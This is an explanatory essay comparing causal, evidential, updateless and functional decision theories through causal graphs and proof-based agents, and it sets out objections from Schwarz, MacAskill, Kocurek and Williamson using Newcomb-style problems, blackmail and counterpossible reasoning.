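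### Input, counterfactual and policy

CDT and UDT each combine three separate choices: the format of the input, what the agent supposes when it considers an option, and whether its options are actions or policies. The format can change without changing the other two. For example, a causal agent that reads U() directly can still two-box, and a UDT agent could use a graph with a node for its program.

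MacDermott and colleagues describe several theories with one kind of graph, which makes the other two choices easier to see. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent called its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of the agent's action D is its decision rule, D̃. If the agent makes only one decision, this rule is its policy. Newcomb's problem becomes:

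```
rule  ->  choice  ->  payoff
rule  ->  predictor's mechanism  ->  prediction  ->  payoff
```

The rule replaces the hidden predisposition. Theories now differ in whether they condition or intervene, and in whether they do so on the action or the rule:

- EDT: E(U | D = d, observations)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observations)
- Updateless CDT: E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory*, tells an agent to choose the output of its decision function that would lead to the best result. MacDermott and colleagues give it the same formula as updateless CDT, but apply the formula to a graph whose arrows also represent logical dependence. Combining these options gives six theories:

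| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT that updates on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

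Updateless CDT chooses differently from CDT in both Newcomb problems but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. FDT differs from updateless CDT only in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Proof-based UDT makes the same choices as FDT in all three problems, but it doesn't intervene on anything. The two choose differently in the Troll Bridge problem. If the logical graph has no arrow from the agent's program to PA's consistency, setting the program's output to "cross" leaves PA consistent, so an FDT agent crosses. The proof searcher assumes that A() returns "cross" and derives whatever follows, including that PA is inconsistent. An objection to FDT therefore may not apply to proof-based UDT.

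### Which other nodes change?

Soares and Fallenstein also sketch a graphical version of UDT, in which the graph has a node for the agent's algorithm. The agent sets this node to each policy in turn, works out the effects and picks the policy with the best ones. For a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, arrows run from the algorithm to both players' moves. If the opponent matches the agent 80 per cent of the time, its move has two parents, the algorithm and a source of randomness X.

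These graphs are easy to draw when the problem states how the opponent works. Otherwise, whoever draws the graph has to recognise when two physical systems run the same algorithm, even if one is written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured. Finding every copy of the agent's algorithm would still not be enough, because other agents may act on an imperfect model of the agent, and some algorithms may correlate with the agent's without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein have no general rule for which of these models and algorithms change when the agent's node changes.

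*Cheating Death in Damascus* bases FDT on *subjunctive dependence*, under which all implementations of the same mathematical function give the same result, even in counterfactuals. This covers exact copies but not the harder cases.

Even a problem involving an exact copy can be drawn as two different causal graphs. MacDermott and colleagues consider a player and its twin, whose policies are compiled from the same source code. Intervening on the player's policy could mean changing the result of one compilation. The source code is then a common cause of two separate policies, and the twin's policy stays the same. Intervening could also mean changing how the code compiles everywhere, in which case the graph has an arrow from the player's policy to the twin's. A causal agent uses the first graph and defects, while a functional agent uses the second and cooperates.

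An experimenter could in principle measure what updateless CDT needs by assigning decision rules to players at random, and observing players would be enough for updateless EDT. FDT needs the effects of changing an algorithm's output everywhere, and nobody knows what experiment would reveal them. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem". They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems whose definitions philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion.

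A logical graph also needs its own version of do(a). In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 when they arrive. She is now in town. In a physical graph, everything downstream of her action lies in the future, so she cannot have observed it yet. But in a logical graph, what her algorithm does in town influences the prediction and therefore whether she gets there, so she has already observed something downstream of the node she is about to set.

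The *logical do-operator* therefore needs a rule for whether to keep such observations, because cutting the arrows into a node does not settle this. If it keeps them, the agent is in town whatever she does, so paying gains her nothing and costs her $100, and she refuses. If it discards them, refusing leaves her in the desert, so she pays.

Statisticians discover causal arrows by checking which facts are independent once others are known. Trying to discover logical arrows the same way requires uncertainty about what programs return, so a reasoner that already knows every program's output would have to reconstruct a state in which it did not yet know these outputs. The arrows it found could depend on which state it chose.

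Proof-based UDT searches for proofs of these dependencies instead of using arrows, but whoever writes U() faces the same difficulties. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent pays if the program starts in the desert and refuses if it starts in town. The writer must also decide which program text correctly describes the driver.

Some problem descriptions cannot be turned into either a graph or a program. Suppose the predictor shows the agent its prediction and must be right about the choice that follows. An agent that takes one box only when the million is absent would always make the prediction wrong. MacDermott and colleagues show that the graph would contain a cycle, from prediction to choice and back. In a program, the predictor would need its own answer as an input to calculate that answer. Both problems disappear if the predictor instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing a particular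 observation.

### Two standards of success

Even when the two sides agree on the inputs, they can disagree about which agent did better. For example, in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, CDT always takes both boxes, whereas UDT leaves the $1,000 behind only if it sees $1 million in the other box.

| | Million present | Million absent | Average |
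|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |

UDT has by far the higher average, but CDT never does worse with the boxes it actually faces.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, prefers to judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. He argues that selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents by this standard, but admits that he cannot prove the standard is the right one. He also grants that FDT might be the better choice for an engineer building a selfish agent to do well over its lifetime in a world like ours.

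A commenter replied that with a perfect predictor, the situations in which FDT does worse could never arise. Schwarz answered that his predictors are fallible, so these situations can occur, though rarely. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that the two camps are trying to do different things. If so, "Which program should I run?" and "What should I do now?" may have different answers.

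The engineer's answer depends on timing, as the self-modifying agent's did. An engineer who acts before someone copies the agent should make it cooperate with its copy, and one who acts afterwards should make it defect.

Schwarz suggests making agents cooperate by changing their goals instead of their decision theory. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, twin prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own adds the two together. The total is 2 or 10 years if she stays silent, depending on what her twin does, and 10 either way if she confesses, so CDT recommends silence. Similarly, a causal agent with enough pride would rather suffer exposure than pay a blackmailer. Cooperation therefore does not require a new decision theory, though UDT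 makes even a purely selfish agent cooperate with its copy.

### Which objections reach the proof searcher

Schwarz's main example is a person whose indiscretion will become public unless she pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim can no longer avoid the blackmail.

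UDT gives the same advice if U() starts before the blackmailer's prediction, provided the blackmailer is accurate enough. Suppose exposure is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the blackmailer is wrong one time in a thousand, a policy of paying costs about $1 on average and one of refusing costs $1,000, so UDT pays. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about one time in a million. Schwarz can stipulate that the blackmailer is that reliable, and his objection then applies to UDT in full.

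In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) generalizes this kind of case into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of what each option will bring should take the best one. UDT violates this principle when it sees the million and leaves the $1,000 behind. It does so because it chooses policies, not because it searches for proofs. If U() starts with the million already in the box, PA proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so the proof searcher takes both. Updateless CDT also violates the principle, though it uses no logical counterfactuals.

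In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have a child. Let a childless life be worth 10, life with a child 3 and not existing 0. If PA proves that the father ran the same program, having a child leads to 3 and remaining childless leads to 0, so UDT also chooses to have the child. If U() gives a 50 per cent chance that the father ran this program, and the father would otherwise have had a child, remaining childless has an expected value of 5, so UDT remains childless.

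A causal agent with the same father stays childless and gets 10. It benefits from having a father who reasoned differently, since a causal father facing this choice would have stayed childless too. A commenter also objected that the father's decision would depend on the grandfather's, and so on without end. Schwarz replied that the match between father and son need not be certain, and that he sees no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

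MacAskill also argues that FDT is deeply indeterminate because it depends on whether two systems run the same or similar algorithms, which often may have no clear answer. Whether PA proves that two program texts return the same value does have a definite answer. But if one of the systems is a brain or a machine, someone must first decide which program it implements, and different reasonable choices may give different proofs. The indeterminacy therefore affects the translation into U(), not the search that follows.

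The dispute about which problems are fair also affects this comparison. When a critic of FDT imagined a government that tortures everyone who accepts the theory, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* dismissed the case as unfair. Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral definition of fairness. Even if a problem is fair only when its outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour, causalists can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because its outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Fallenstein's definition of an extensional problem is more precise, but it relies on comparing what different programs earn, so a causalist who rejects that comparison has no reason to accept the definition as the test of a rational choice.

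### When the supposition is impossible

Schwarz's other objections are about supposing that a mathematical function returns something it does not. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept every consequence of a false assumption, however absurd. If FDT's suppositions work this way, two-boxing would imply that the same box is empty, is full and contains a round square.

The difference between truth and provability helps proof-based UDT, although Schwarz says it won't. PA proves every consequence of "A() returns 1" only if it can refute that statement, which happens only if the agent gets the best outcome on its list. But the consequences PA does prove can mislead the agent, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

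He also asks whether an agent may hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed when it supposes that FDT answers one problem differently. When a proof searcher adds the assumption "A() returns 1" to PA, everything PA already proves stays proven, including facts about other programs and problems.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues, much as Schwarz did, that most agents don't need impossible suppositions. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer either to the function the agent actually uses or to whichever function it uses in the situation under consideration. On the second reading, "my decision algorithm returns one-boxing" is an ordinary supposition, because the agent could have used a different function. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to give FDT's usual recommendations, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

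The two readings differ only for an agent that is uncertain which algorithm it uses. People are nearly always uncertain, although Kocurek allows for exceptions after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans. An artificial agent with access to its source code may be certain, as proof-based UDT is. An agent that is certain still needs the impossible supposition.

Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the orthodox view, that of Lewis and Stalnaker, on which every counterpossible is true. He argues as follows:

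1. Whether "if A were so, B would be so" is true depends on whether B is true in the relevant possible worlds where A is true.
2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so changing B makes no difference. All counterfactuals with this "if" part are therefore true, or all are false.
3. "If A were so, A would be so" is always true.
4. All of them are therefore true.

Williamson supports this with proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician can argue that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite, where p! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p. This conditional is part of a good proof even though its consequent is impossible. An account that evaluates counterpossibles at impossible worlds, where the usual consequences of an assumption may fail, risks making such conditionals false.

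On his view, some counterpossibles seem false because people usually judge a conditional by imagining that its first part is true and asking whether they would then accept the second. This habit is useful but fails when the first part is impossible.

If Williamson is right, "if A() returned 1, U() would return 1000" and "if A() returned 1, U() would return 0" are both true whenever A() returns 2. An agent could not use the truth of such statements to rank its options, so FDT in its impossible form would need the orthodox view to be false. Proof-based UDT can accept the orthodox view, because it acts on what PA proves. Williamson notes that a true counterpossible can be useless in a proof. On his view, it is true that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing this conditional, because he would have had to establish it first.

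An agent that used probabilities instead of proofs would face another of Schwarz's objections. When the agent supposes something impossible, its probabilities may no longer obey the laws of probability. Williamson makes a similar point about conditional probabilities. A supposition that holds in no possible case implies both B and not-B, so each should have probability 1 given that supposition, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

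Kocurek replies that this confuses two uses of words like "not". A theorist uses "not" in its ordinary sense to state the laws of probability, but an agent supposing something impossible may interpret its own "not" differently. The agent can then be certain of what it writes as "B and not-B" while its probabilities, as the theorist describes them, still obey the laws. On this view, supposing the impossible means considering other interpretations of one's own terms. Kocurek acknowledges that there are very many interpretations and that context must determine which are reasonable. For FDT, choosing among them raises the same question as the logical graph does, namely what else changes when one algorithm returns a different answer.
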